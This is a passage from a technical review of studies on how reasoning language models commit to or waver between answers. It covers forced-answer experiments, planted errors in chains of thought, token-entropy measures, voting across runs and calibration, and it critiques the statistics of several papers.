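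To test whether the text after the boundary matters, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025, changing each selected number by up to 5. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and discarded the rest of the trace, the model gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier text intact, it gave its original answer in 95%. When they altered half the numbers instead, the rates fell to 27% and 72%.

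The earlier reasoning clearly matters more, but the comparison is uneven. When the later numbers were wrong, the model could still read the whole correct derivation, while in the other condition it had no correct text to use. Even so, the answer changed in 28% of runs when half the later numbers were wrong, so the later text can influence the answer if it contains errors, even if it normally has little effect.

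The researchers also checked how often sentences opened with words such as "wait" and "but". In all three models they tested, these words were about as common after the boundary as before it. Counting them therefore can't show whether a model's answer is still open, and could make the model seem undecided long after its forced answer has stopped changing.

Scalena and colleagues point out that the text added to force an answer pushes the model to commit to one it might have continued to question. The method also records only the top answer, so a sentence that raised a rival answer's probability from 5% to 45% would not change the recorded sequence of answers.

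### Making models reason longer

If indecision makes models abandon right answers, encouraging them to reason longer should sometimes reduce accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to find such cases. In the controlled tests, they asked models for more or less reasoning, for instance by specifying a token budget. In the natural tests, they let models decide how long to reason, sampled five responses to each question, and compared the shortest with the longest.

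The simplest task was to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contained irrelevant probabilities or Python code. The answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but with longer reasoning its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the probabilities and about 80% with the code. In the traces, models often began with the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the details. Such traces show both indecision and overcommitment, since the model abandons the right answer and keeps returning to a wrong approach.

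OpenAI's o3 was better at ignoring the irrelevant material, but it struggled with trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. One question resembled the birthday paradox, about the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asked only how many rooms there were. Adding irrelevant text improved o3's accuracy on these questions, perhaps because it made the puzzle harder to recognize. Gema and colleagues infer that when the models recognize the framing, they apply a memorized, complex solution. This looks more like overcommitment, and it begins with how the model reads the question.

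In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with real grades. The correlation between study hours and Claude Opus 4's predictions fell from 0.43 without reasoning to 0.22 at the largest reasoning budget, as the model gave more weight to sleep and stress. When the prompt included 16 examples with real grades to check against, this correlation stayed between 0.84 and 0.88 at every budget, so the extra reasoning did much less harm.

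Logic puzzles produced the clearest signs of indecision. When the models chose how long to reason, Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were all less accurate in their longer responses. The shortest traces worked through the clues systematically, while the longest tried every possible arrangement and second-guessed earlier deductions. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, R1 still got worse as the budget grew, but o3's changes were mostly within the margin of error, and Claude Opus 4 improved, declined and then recovered.

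Gema and colleagues take the stronger decline in the natural tests as a sign that models allocate their own reasoning badly. But even on the same question, a trace may become long because the reasoning was already going wrong. The controlled tests are better evidence that length itself does harm, though their results varied between models and tasks.

The models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks when they reasoned for longer, so the study shows that extra reasoning can hurt in several ways, but not that it usually does. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have different weaknesses.

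### Answers that change as the budget grows

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested two 32-billion-parameter models, s1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model started to finish early, they added "Wait" to make it continue, and when it reached the budget, they made it answer. They call a change from wrong to right a positive flip (a repair in the earlier calculation) and a change from right to wrong a negative flip (a spoil).

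| Token budget | R1-32B, AIME | s1-32B, AIME | R1-32B, GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% | 41.4% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% | 48.2% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% | 54.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% | 54.9% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% | 53.1% |

The paper reports that negative flips outnumber positive ones from about 7,000 tokens, but its table of flips conflicts with the caption. According to the caption, each row counts all flips between the stated budget and 16,000 tokens. Rows with larger budgets cover a shorter range, so their counts should be no higher, and the count at 16,000 tokens should be zero. But the number of negative flips rises from 31 in the row for 1,000 tokens to 83 in the row for 16,000.

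The table also conflicts with the accuracy results. It shows 43 positive and 61 negative flips from 8,000 tokens onwards, which would be a net loss of 18 right answers on the 60 AIME problems, or 30 percentage points, but the reported accuracy rises by 1.1 points over the same range. Reading each row as the flips at a single budget doesn't resolve the conflict, because the row for 1,000 tokens contains 173 flips and 60 problems can produce at most 60 in one step.

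The accuracy figures should also be treated with caution. The paper describes deterministic answers to 60 problems, so each accuracy should correspond to a whole number of problems, but 55.8% of 60 is about 33.5. Averaging over repeated runs could produce that figure, though the paper doesn't describe any. The general shape of the curves is plausible, with large early gains, little change after about 8,000 tokens, and possibly a small decline at the end. The counts of flips aren't reliable enough to estimate repair and spoil rates.

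If the late decline is real, constant repair and spoil rates like those in the earlier table can't explain it, because they move accuracy steadily towards its long-run level. A rise followed by a fall requires either rates that change as the trace grows or a mix of questions with different rates. The second explanation has some support from Zhou and colleagues, who found that accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest. If every problem gets the same token budget, accuracy may already be falling on some easy problems while it is still rising on hard ones.

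The method may also contribute to the decline. At small budgets, it cuts off unfinished traces, so the early gains partly come from letting the model finish. At large budgets, it repeatedly inserts a word that prompts doubt when the model would otherwise stop. Accuracy was similarly low in these forced traces and in traces that naturally grew past 8,000 tokens. But naturally long traces tend to come from hard problems, so difficulty could explain the errors.

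### Planted errors

An overcommitted model should have trouble recovering from a mistake in its reasoning. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this on nine open models. They chose 600 mathematics problems that every model had solved, cut each model's correct traces at one of five points, and altered them there. Some changes added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, while others inserted random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the beginning of an unrelated chain of reasoning. The model then continued each altered trace eight times, and the researchers counted a recovery if at least five answers were right.

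Recovery was nearly perfect in most cases, but harder when the change came early or the model was small. Science and logic questions gave similar results. Two of the larger models, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B, stayed more than 99% accurate after up to five successive wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between those steps.

The models used extra tokens to recover. A planted wrong step lengthened the trace by 9–32% in eight of the nine models. An inserted Wikipedia paragraph, which contained no mathematical error, usually lengthened it much more, by 53–167% in most models and 665% in the smallest. The errors can't explain most of the increase in Phi-4-reasoning-plus, an exception whose traces grew by about 400% even after a correct inserted step.

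Expressions of doubt seemed to contribute to recovery. They normally made up about 15% of sentences, rose sharply after a change, and returned to normal within about five sentences. When another model rewrote the earlier reasoning in a more assertive style, doubt fell to about 8% of the sentences that followed, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. Rewriting the opening also shortened many traces by about 60%. The researchers checked that the rewriting preserved the meaning, so a change of style alone may make a model check less and stop sooner.

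Deliberately adding doubt had a more limited effect. On the logic questions, von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" immediately after each change. This raised recovery by up to 20.5 points when the inserted text was the beginning of an unrelated chain of reasoning, but by less than one point when it was a wrong step, though the models already corrected most wrong steps without help. Adding "Wait" seems to help bring a model back to the question.

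The researchers also had one model continue another's altered trace. QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% of cases when the trace came from the weak DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The weak model recovered in 67.1% of cases when it continued QwQ's trace, hardly more than the 65.3% with its own. In this test, the ability of the model that continued the trace mattered much more than the quality of the trace it was given.

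### Poor openings

Other experiments found much worse recovery. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) used openings that models had produced themselves. For each model, the researchers chose ten AIME 2024 problems that it solved only some of the time and took one wrong response to each. They kept the first 15% of each response and had the model continue it 16 times. Average accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when the model started the same problems afresh. The paper calls this the "prefix dominance trap".

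*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found even larger losses after injecting irrelevant, incorrect or misdirecting thoughts into models' reasoning. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% of its original value. Large models were nearly perfect at identifying irrelevant thoughts as unhelpful when asked, but often failed to recover when the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning. When the injected thoughts were short and irrelevant, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest.

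Different models alone don't explain the conflict, because both the planted-error study and the poor-opening study tested QwQ-32B. But the studies used very different problems. In the planted-error study, every model had already solved every problem, so each had plenty of ability to spare. The poor-opening study used only problems on which the model was unreliable, where a small disadvantage could easily change the result.

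The errors also differed. A planted error is usually a single step that another model wrote, placed after reasoning that had been going well. It may clash with the surrounding text, which gives the model a reason to stop and check. A poor opening comes from the model itself and may reflect a misunderstanding that the model would repeat if it checked. It may also contain no explicit error and just begin an approach that the model finds difficult to complete.

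The way the planted-error study scores recovery could also hide part of the damage. If every continuation had an 80% chance of being right, at least five out of eight would be right 94% of the time, so a fall in average accuracy from 100% to 80% would look like a fall of only 6 points.

The size of the fall in the poor-opening study also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers picked openings from responses known to have ended badly and compared them with a mix of good and bad openings. Some difference is almost inevitable unless the first 15% of a trace has no bearing on the outcome. The study shows that a model's early choices have lasting effects, but not how many of the failures came from the model sticking to a wrong idea. In some continuations, the model may have abandoned the opening and then failed for another reason.

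Testing both planted errors and reused poor openings on the same problems would show which of these differences matters most. For now, most plausibly, reasoning models recover well from isolated mistakes on problems they can comfortably solve, but less well from their own poor openings on problems near the limit of their ability.

### Regenerating the end of a trace

In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test near the end of the reasoning. They removed the last quarter of each trace, had the model rewrite it, and checked whether the same answer returned. They included only problems the model had answered both rightly and wrongly, and averaged the results over problems, which reduces the influence of difficulty. The table shows how often right and wrong answers returned on an olympiad-level science benchmark and on AIME 2025.

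| Model | Science: right | Science: wrong | AIME: right | AIME: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 22.3% | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.4% | 14.0% | 87.8% | 42.6% |
| Nemotron3-30B | 50.9% | 24.7% | 74.7% | 38.2% |
| Nemotron2-9B | 45.0% | 37.5% | 69.5% | 43.2% |
| Ministral3-14B | 56.4% | 26.0% | 77.3% | 26.1% |

Right answers returned more often than wrong ones for every model, both here and on two other mathematics benchmarks. Wrong answers were therefore less firmly fixed than right ones on average, even three-quarters of the way through the trace. This counts against the idea that in most failures the model is locked into its answer, though a wrong answer that returns 62% of the time is still fairly firmly fixed.

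The same model can also give very different results on different tasks. GPT-OSS-120B returned to its wrong AIME answers in most cases, but to its wrong science answers in fewer than a quarter. Iwase and colleagues suggest that mathematical errors may come from consistent miscalculations and scientific ones from gaps in knowledge, but they haven't tested this. Right answers were also less stable in science, so part of the difference may come from the benchmark rather than from how the model fails.

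These figures resemble repair and spoil rates but differ from them. A right answer that doesn't return has been spoiled, which happened in 4.5% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME and 34% in science. But a wrong answer may be replaced by another wrong one, so the rate at which wrong answers disappear is only an upper limit on the repair rate. The model also replaces its earlier ending in this test, whereas in ordinary reasoning it would add to that ending and keep the old text in its context.

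The difference in stability is useful even if its cause is unknown. Self-consistency, a common way to improve accuracy, samples several traces for a question and chooses the most common answer. With only two possible answers, this works in the long run if more than half the traces are right. Iwase and colleagues instead have the model rewrite the end of each trace, then give extra weight to answers that reappear.

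Suppose a share p of the original answers is right, and that right answers return with chance a and wrong ones with chance b. When an answer doesn't return, the original and the rewritten trace support opposite answers with equal weight, so they cancel out. Only the answers that return affect the result, and the right one wins if pa is greater than (1 − p)b, which means that

p > b/(a + b).

With GPT-OSS-120B's science figures, the threshold is 0.223/(0.660 + 0.223), or about 25%. The method could then find the right answer even if only three traces in ten reached it at first. Real questions have more than two possible answers, so the formula is only a guide. Across the five models and four benchmarks, the method typically needed 4.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary voting to come close to ordinary voting's best accuracy. It helped least when single traces were already nearly as accurate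 as the vote.

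## Token probabilities and confidence

Before writing each token, a model computes a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can record these probabilities during a single run, without cutting or editing the trace, and use them to estimate how uncertain the model was at each point. Thoria and colleagues use only such records to distinguish their two kinds of failure, committed failure and persistent uncertainty.

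### Measuring uncertainty along a trace

Two of their measures are entropy and margin. Entropy is −Σ p ln p over the candidate tokens, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities. In this invented example, the model writes three tokens and has three candidates for each.

| Token | Candidate probabilities | Entropy | Margin |
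|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.09 | 0.10 |

The model is nearly certain about token 1. Token 2 has the smallest margin because two candidates are almost tied, and token 3 has the highest entropy because all three candidates are plausible. The three other measures are the negative log probability of the top token, the number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability, and the share of candidates that are almost as likely as the top one.

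Thoria and colleagues take the mean and the maximum of each measure over a window that starts at the beginning of the trace. In the example, a two-token window has a mean entropy of 0.63 and a maximum of 0.86, and a three-token window has a mean of 0.78 and a maximum of 1.09. The real windows cover the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, or the full trace. For each window, a simple classifier (logistic regression) uses these ten numbers to predict whether the final answer will be wrong.

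The classifier is scored on precision, the share of flagged traces that fail, and recall, the share of failures that it flags. If 20 of 100 traces fail and the classifier flags 25, including 15 of the failures, its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. Flagging more traces usually raises recall and lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) summarizes this trade-off as one number between 0 and 1, and random guessing gets a score about equal to the failure rate.

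### Two curve shapes

Plotting PR-AUC against window length gives a curve for each pair of a model and a dataset. In committed failure, the curve rises to an early peak and then falls. Thoria and colleagues call the peak the commitment point, and argue that the model has by then locked onto a wrong path, so later tokens only dilute the signal. In persistent uncertainty, the curve keeps rising and no early window beats the full trace, because the model never settles. These are four of the curves, on coding problems (LiveCodeBench), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and graduate-level science (GPQA):

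| Pair | 128 | 256 | 400 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | Full | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B, LiveCodeBench | 0.420 | 0.430 | 0.383 | 0.381 | 0.374 | 0.374 | 0.374 | Committed |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 0.376 | 0.462 | 0.490 | 0.516 | 0.537 | 0.545 | 0.545 | Persistent |
| GPT-4o, GPQA | 0.521 | 0.586 | 0.603 | 0.603 | 0.640 | 0.635 | 0.635 | Committed |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GPQA | 0.153 | 0.200 | 0.302 | 0.262 | 0.249 | 0.267 | 0.267 | Persistent |

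The researchers split one of their 20 model-dataset pairs into four levels of difficulty, making 23 pairs in total. Of these, 14 were committed and 9 persistent. Their framework predicts that the best early window will beat the full trace in committed pairs and lose to it in persistent ones. This prediction held in 20 of the 23 pairs. In the committed pairs, the early window's pooled advantage was 0.013 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.020).

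### Problems with the labels

Much of this agreement follows from how Thoria and colleagues label the pairs. They label a pair committed when an early window beats the full trace, so all 14 committed pairs were guaranteed to show an early advantage. They report a probability of 0.00006 for this result, which is the chance of 14 heads in 14 coin tosses, but the label already depends on the result being tested. The prediction held in six of the nine persistent pairs, and nine coin tosses would give six or more heads about 25% of the time.

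Choosing the best of several windows also inflates the advantage. If no window were truly better than the full trace, and the six estimates were independent, at least one would look better 98% of the time. The real windows overlap, so the figure would be lower, but the highest of several noisy estimates still tends to be too high. Choosing the window on half of the questions and measuring its advantage on the rest would avoid this bias. Even with the best window, the interval includes zero for 9 of the 11 committed pairs that weren't split by difficulty.

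Some labels don't match the curves. GPT-4o's two curves have almost the same shape, but one is labeled committed because it dips by 0.005 at the end. Qwen3.5-9B's curve on GPQA has a much clearer peak but is labeled persistent. This is probably because the labeling rule requires reasonable confidence that the advantage is real, and Qwen's estimate is very imprecise. If so, the label partly reflects how much data there was.

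Even a reliable early peak wouldn't show that a model had committed to one approach. The classifier compares failed and successful traces from different questions, so early uncertainty may only mean that a question is hard. Averaging over more tokens could dilute that signal even if the model later changed its approach repeatedly. A rising curve also has other explanations, because full-trace features partly measure length. The maximum of a measure can't decrease as the window grows, and failed traces tend to be longer. Thoria and colleagues remove the text after the final answer, but this doesn't equalize the amount of reasoning before it.

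A model can be uncertain about wording while following one approach throughout, so lasting uncertainty doesn't mean that it keeps switching approaches. It can also abandon one approach after another with high confidence each time.

All six models with results on more than one dataset were labeled committed on some datasets and persistent on others. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, was persistent on grade-school mathematics and science but committed on competition mathematics and coding. Each dataset also produced both labels. The way a model fails may therefore depend on the combination of model and task rather than being a fixed trait of the model, though noisy labels would produce the same mixture.

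### Differences between single traces

A model-dataset label is a poor guide to any one failure. Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, measured how much traces differ within the same model-dataset pair. They tested 16 open models on four sets of mathematics and science questions, pausing each trace every 16 tokens to sample 16 continuations and record their final answers. The samples show which answer is most common at each point, how often the most common answer changes, and when one answer reaches at least 80% of the continuations and stays there.

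Based on their figures, differences between traces within a pair account for about 60% of the variance in how often the lead changes and 64% of the variance in when the model settles. Some of this variance is noise because 16 continuations give only a rough estimate, and the traces were short, at most 600 tokens. But using a single label per pair would discard most of the measured variation.

According to the same study, entropy alone can't detect a change of answer. If 80% of the continuations lead to the answer 12 and 20% to 18, the entropy of the answers is 0.50. If the shares later swap, the leading answer changes but the entropy stays at 0.50. Early commitment isn't in itself a sign of failure, since the pairs with the highest accuracy tended to switch less and settle earlier than average.

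In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, Zhao (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B solve 300 grade-school problems, sampled five answers after each step, and checked whether the entropy of those answers ever rose. Traces in which it never rose were right 68.8% of the time, against 46.8% for the rest. By these percentages, 111 traces were wrong, and entropy never rose in 69 of them but rose at least once in the other 42. One model on one dataset therefore produced some failures that looked like overcommitment and others that looked like indecision. However, entropy also never rose in 152 of the 189 right traces, so the absence of a rise doesn't identify overcommitment.

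The size of Zhao's effect is uncertain. The same model was right on 63% of this random sample but on about 90% of the full test set, a gap too large to come from the choice of questions. The difference between the two groups also shrank from 21.9 points to 11.5 in the full run.

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Thinking's uncertainty about the answer stayed high, then dropped abruptly to a stable low level. This resembles the sudden commitment that researchers found by forcing answers. The drop shows when a model settles on an answer, but not whether that answer is right.

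### Repeated runs

Thoria and colleagues conclude from their two kinds of failure that self-consistency, which takes a vote across runs, is worth the extra compute when a model is persistently uncertain, because its runs should disagree. A model committed to a wrong approach should give the same wrong answer in every run, so voting will confirm the error. They tested this on GPQA with 15 runs per question for one committed pair (Gemma4-31B) and two persistent ones (Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B).

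One test of when voting could be skipped ranked questions by the model's confidence in a single run. For Gemma, the vote made no errors on the 30% of questions with the highest confidence. For Qwen3.5-9B, the vote made no errors on the top 20%, but the top 30% included about two of its 24 errors. A difference of two questions is weak evidence for treating the two kinds of failure differently. The test also checks whether the vote was right on the skipped questions, but a user who skips the vote needs the single run's answer to be right.

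Other results from the same experiment count against the idea that committed failures repeat. Gemma failed on 43 questions in a single run but on 20 by majority vote, so voting removed at least half of the errors in the pair where it should have helped least. Agreement between runs predicted failure about equally well in all three pairs (a PR-AUC of roughly 0.78), although it should have been misleading in a committed pair. Adding the token measures to the agreement score helped Gemma least, by 0.026, compared with 0.035 and 0.045 for the Qwen models, but all three gains were small enough to be chance.

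Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied repetition more broadly. They ran each question at least 30 times and divided a model's error into bias, the part that is the same in every run, and variance, the part that changes between runs. The share due to variance is

variance / (bias² + variance).

A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors have no consistent direction scores close to 1. For Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, this score was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning. Those questions are also harder, so the researchers split the runs for each question at their median length. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, though accuracy was similar in both halves.

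This makes it unlikely that most long failures are errors that a model repeats every time. But it doesn't rule out overcommitment within a run. A model could start each run with a different wrong guess and stick with it to the end, and its runs would still disagree.

### Two opposed theories

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a theory of overcommitment called the Hypothesis Lock-In Model. It has three stages:

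1. The model forms a first guess, which may be implicit in its opening tokens.
2. It generates each later token based on the question, the first guess and everything written so far.
3. It gives an answer and a level of confidence based on the whole text.

The theory assumes that text supporting the first guess makes further supporting text more likely, and that confidence rises with the amount of support. It also assumes that whether the answer is right depends only on the first guess. Under these assumptions, confidence grows as the reasoning gets longer, while accuracy stays the same. If 60% of first guesses are right and average confidence rises from 70% to 95%, the gap between confidence and accuracy widens from 10 points to 35.

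The theory assumes, rather than shows, that models stop revising their answers, and works out what would then happen to their confidence. In terms of the earlier calculation, this means the repair and spoil rates are both zero. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can revise a first guess partway through.

In the opposite theory, small errors accumulate until the model loses its direction. Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, defines the "decision advantage" as 1 minus twice the probability of error in a choice between two conclusions. An accuracy of 90% gives an advantage of 0.8, and guessing gives 0. Liao assumes that each step makes any two possible states of the model harder to tell apart, by a factor η below 1. After L steps, the advantage is then at most

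ρ₀ηᴸ,

where ρ₀ is the starting advantage. If η is 0.999, an initial accuracy of 90% could fall to 60% after about 1,390 steps. If it is 0.9999, that would take about 13,900. The paper doesn't estimate η for any language model, so the formula doesn't say whether the limit matters at realistic lengths.

Assuming a shrinking factor again comes close to assuming the result. In the earlier two-answer calculation, accuracy drifts to 50% if the repair and spoil rates are equal, but not if repair is more likely. Liao's result therefore holds only if errors erase information about the right answer faster than new reasoning can recover it. But a language model normally has the exact question in its context at every step, so it can work out the answer again.

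The two theories also conflict over the influence of early text. Under Liao's assumption, two traces that began with different guesses become more alike with every step, until you can't tell which guess each began with. Lock-in requires the first guess to keep or gain influence, so the two theories can't both be true of the same guess in the same trace.

Liao's tests with language models don't settle the matter. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o played a text game, with or without periodic resets and a rule against repeated moves, and the restricted agents explored more rooms. The number of rooms explored doesn't measure the decay of decision advantage. The experiment also reused a model's reply whenever the same room and available actions came up again, so an agent without the restrictions could walk in circles by repeating the same moves, without accumulating random errors.

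### Does reasoning decay with length?

In a simpler version of the accumulation theory, every token is a chance to fail. With an independent error probability of 0.1% per token, only 0.005% of 10,000-token traces would be free of errors. In *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), Arbuzov, Dong and Bei object that only about 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context. If only 5% of the tokens carried the risk, about 61% of traces would be free of errors. They add that voting can remove many of the errors at these important tokens because the errors tend to differ between samples.

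Training on long traces can lower accuracy at first. *Through the Valley* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 30% of its arithmetic accuracy after training on 8,000 such traces, and attributes the loss to compounding errors. The model's average answer grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. But accuracy gradually recovered with more training data of the same kind, so length alone doesn't seem to determine accuracy.

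Accuracy among unfinished traces can also fall with length when no answer gets worse. Suppose four traces are running and three have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining traces falls from 75% to 50%. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separated this effect from real changes in answers. For a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy among unfinished MATH-500 traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy on the same traces rose by 8.5 points over time, but the departure of finished traces took away 16.8. The pattern was similar in the other five models wherever accuracy among unfinished traces fell, though with a limit of 16,384 tokens the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

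These results count against steady decay, at least in small models on mathematics. They don't fit complete lock-in either, because answers that never changed couldn't improve. The researchers also inserted a false correction with a wrong answer into 90 traces that had reached the right one. Answers forced immediately afterwards were right only 32.2% of the time. When the model continued reasoning instead, it ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. A wrong answer in the context therefore doesn't have to determine the final answer, though the model may give up its own first guess less easily than an inserted sentence.

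Zhou and colleagues also show why predicting failure differs from detecting commitment. Two traces can each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer, while the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first and a 25% chance in the second. Continuing lowers the chance of a right answer in the first trace and raises it in the second, but a perfect predictor of the final result would give both the same score. The classifier in Thoria and colleagues' study predicts the final result, so it has this limitation.

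*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) changed the record of a model's earlier turns in a long task to include more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and this happened in larger models too. Even with a perfect record, accuracy was lower than at the start. The effect of the mistakes lies between the two theories, since early errors kept their influence, as lock-in would suggest, but did so by making new errors more likely.

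### Confidence and calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure of a mismatch is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

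Suppose a model gives five answers with 90% confidence, of which three are right, and five with 60% confidence, of which four are right. It is overconfident by 30 points on the first five and underconfident by 20 on the second five, so its calibration error is 25 points. Its average confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 70%, so the overall gap is 5 points, because the two errors partly cancel. The overall gap can't be larger than the calibration error.

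Hiremath and Hiremath's results break this rule. They gave Llama-3.1-8B trick questions with four different instructions about how much to reason.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

With heavy reasoning, the gap is 0.245, so the calibration error must be at least 0.245, but the paper reports 0.015. The same conflict appears in every row, so at least one of the two columns must be wrong. Averaging over the study's three runs can't explain differences this large. The paper also states that the gap exceeds 0.25 at every level of reasoning, but two of the gaps it reports do not.

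Neither column supports the theory, which predicts that calibration error will fall and then rise as reasoning increases. The reported error instead rises and then falls, and is lowest with the most reasoning. The overconfidence gap is also smallest there, at half its size without reasoning. Accuracy rose by nearly 28 points overall, which wouldn't happen if the first guess determined the answer. The data are also weak, since there were only 47 questions and only 42% of replies from the study's two Llama models were usable. The models may have been less likely to give a usable reply when they were uncertain, which would exaggerate overconfidence.

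Zhao's figures follow the rule. Nearly all the confidence scores lay between 0.80 and 0.82 and accuracy was 63%, so the gap was about 0.18, close to the calibration error of 0.186. The error rose to 0.312 by the eighth step, but this may not reflect growing overconfidence, because average confidence hardly changed and only longer traces have an eighth step. If those traces came from harder questions, lower accuracy alone would raise the error. The error also depends on the formula for converting token probabilities into confidence. Four formulas applied to the same first steps gave errors from 0.133 to 0.265.

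Studies disagree about whether reasoning improves the calibration of models' stated confidence. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated how confident experts were in statements about climate science. Its average estimate was too high by 6 points without reasoning and by 21.3 points with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) measured models' confidence in their own answers and found that reasoning models became better calibrated as they reasoned. Forcing them to reason longer didn't necessarily improve calibration further.

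## Experiments with images

In a text-only problem, it's hard to tell whether a model misunderstood the question or went wrong later, because the question and the reasoning are both text. Vision-language models, which also take images as input, make these errors easier to distinguish. Researchers can move information from the text into the image, add misleading objects, or replace the image halfway through the reasoning while leaving the written reasoning unchanged.

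### Answer inertia

Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, tracked how answers developed in 18 open models from the Qwen-VL and InternVL families. Developers had trained six to reason at length and the other twelve only to follow instructions. The models answered multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and school science in at most five reasoning steps. Before any reasoning (step 0) and after each step, the researchers forced an answer by adding "Answer:" and measured the model's confidence by recording the probability of each answer letter.

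When a trace ended in a wrong answer, that answer usually had a high probability from early on and kept or increased it, while the probability of the correct answer fell. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues call this "answer inertia", meaning that later steps tend to reinforce an early answer instead of revising it. Part of this pattern is expected when traces are sorted by their final answers, because the answer a model gives must be the most probable one at the end. The early separation between right and wrong traces is more informative, though averaging over many traces could hide some that switched back and forth between answers.

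Five steps leave little room for revision, so the researchers also let four models reason without a limit. They recorded the step after which the leading answer never changed.

| Model | Right answers settle at step | Wrong answers settle at step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, instruction-tuned | 1.30 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning-trained | 4.78 | 2.90 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.94 | 1.42 |
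| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning-trained | 2.00 | 2.31 |

Both reasoning-trained models settled later than their instruction-tuned versions. The reasoning-trained Qwen model settled on wrong answers sooner than on right ones, at a median of step 1 versus step 6. This is consistent with overcommitment, but the other three models settled on wrong answers slightly later than on right ones.

One geometry problem shows why these records need careful reading. Two lines cross, angle 1 is 50°, and the model must find angle 2, which is opposite angle 1 and therefore also 50°. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking chose 50° before reasoning, switched to 130° at the first step, and kept that answer because it treated the angles as neighbors on a straight line. Qwen2.5-VL-32B started with 130°, moved to 50° after a step that only restated the size of angle 1, and then returned to 130°. Its brief change may mean only that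 "50°" had just appeared in the text.

### Net gain

To measure whether reasoning corrects answers, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues compare the answer before any reasoning with the final one. Their "net gain" is

(wrong answers that become right ÷ all answers wrong at first) − (right answers that become wrong ÷ all answers right at first).

The first fraction is the repair rate, r, and the second is the spoil rate, s. We count the whole trace as one pass, so the net gain is r − s.

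The mathematics questions came from MathVerse, which presents each problem in several versions. In the text-dominant version, the text describes the problem in full next to the diagram. The later versions move more of the information into the image, until the question itself appears there. The paper lists how many of the 436 answers changed in each version for Qwen3-VL-8B, which gives these rates:

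| Version | Reasoning-trained: repair | Spoil | Net gain | Instruction-tuned: repair | Spoil | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | 59.9% | 3.9% | 55.9 | 58.5% | 11.0% | 47.5 |
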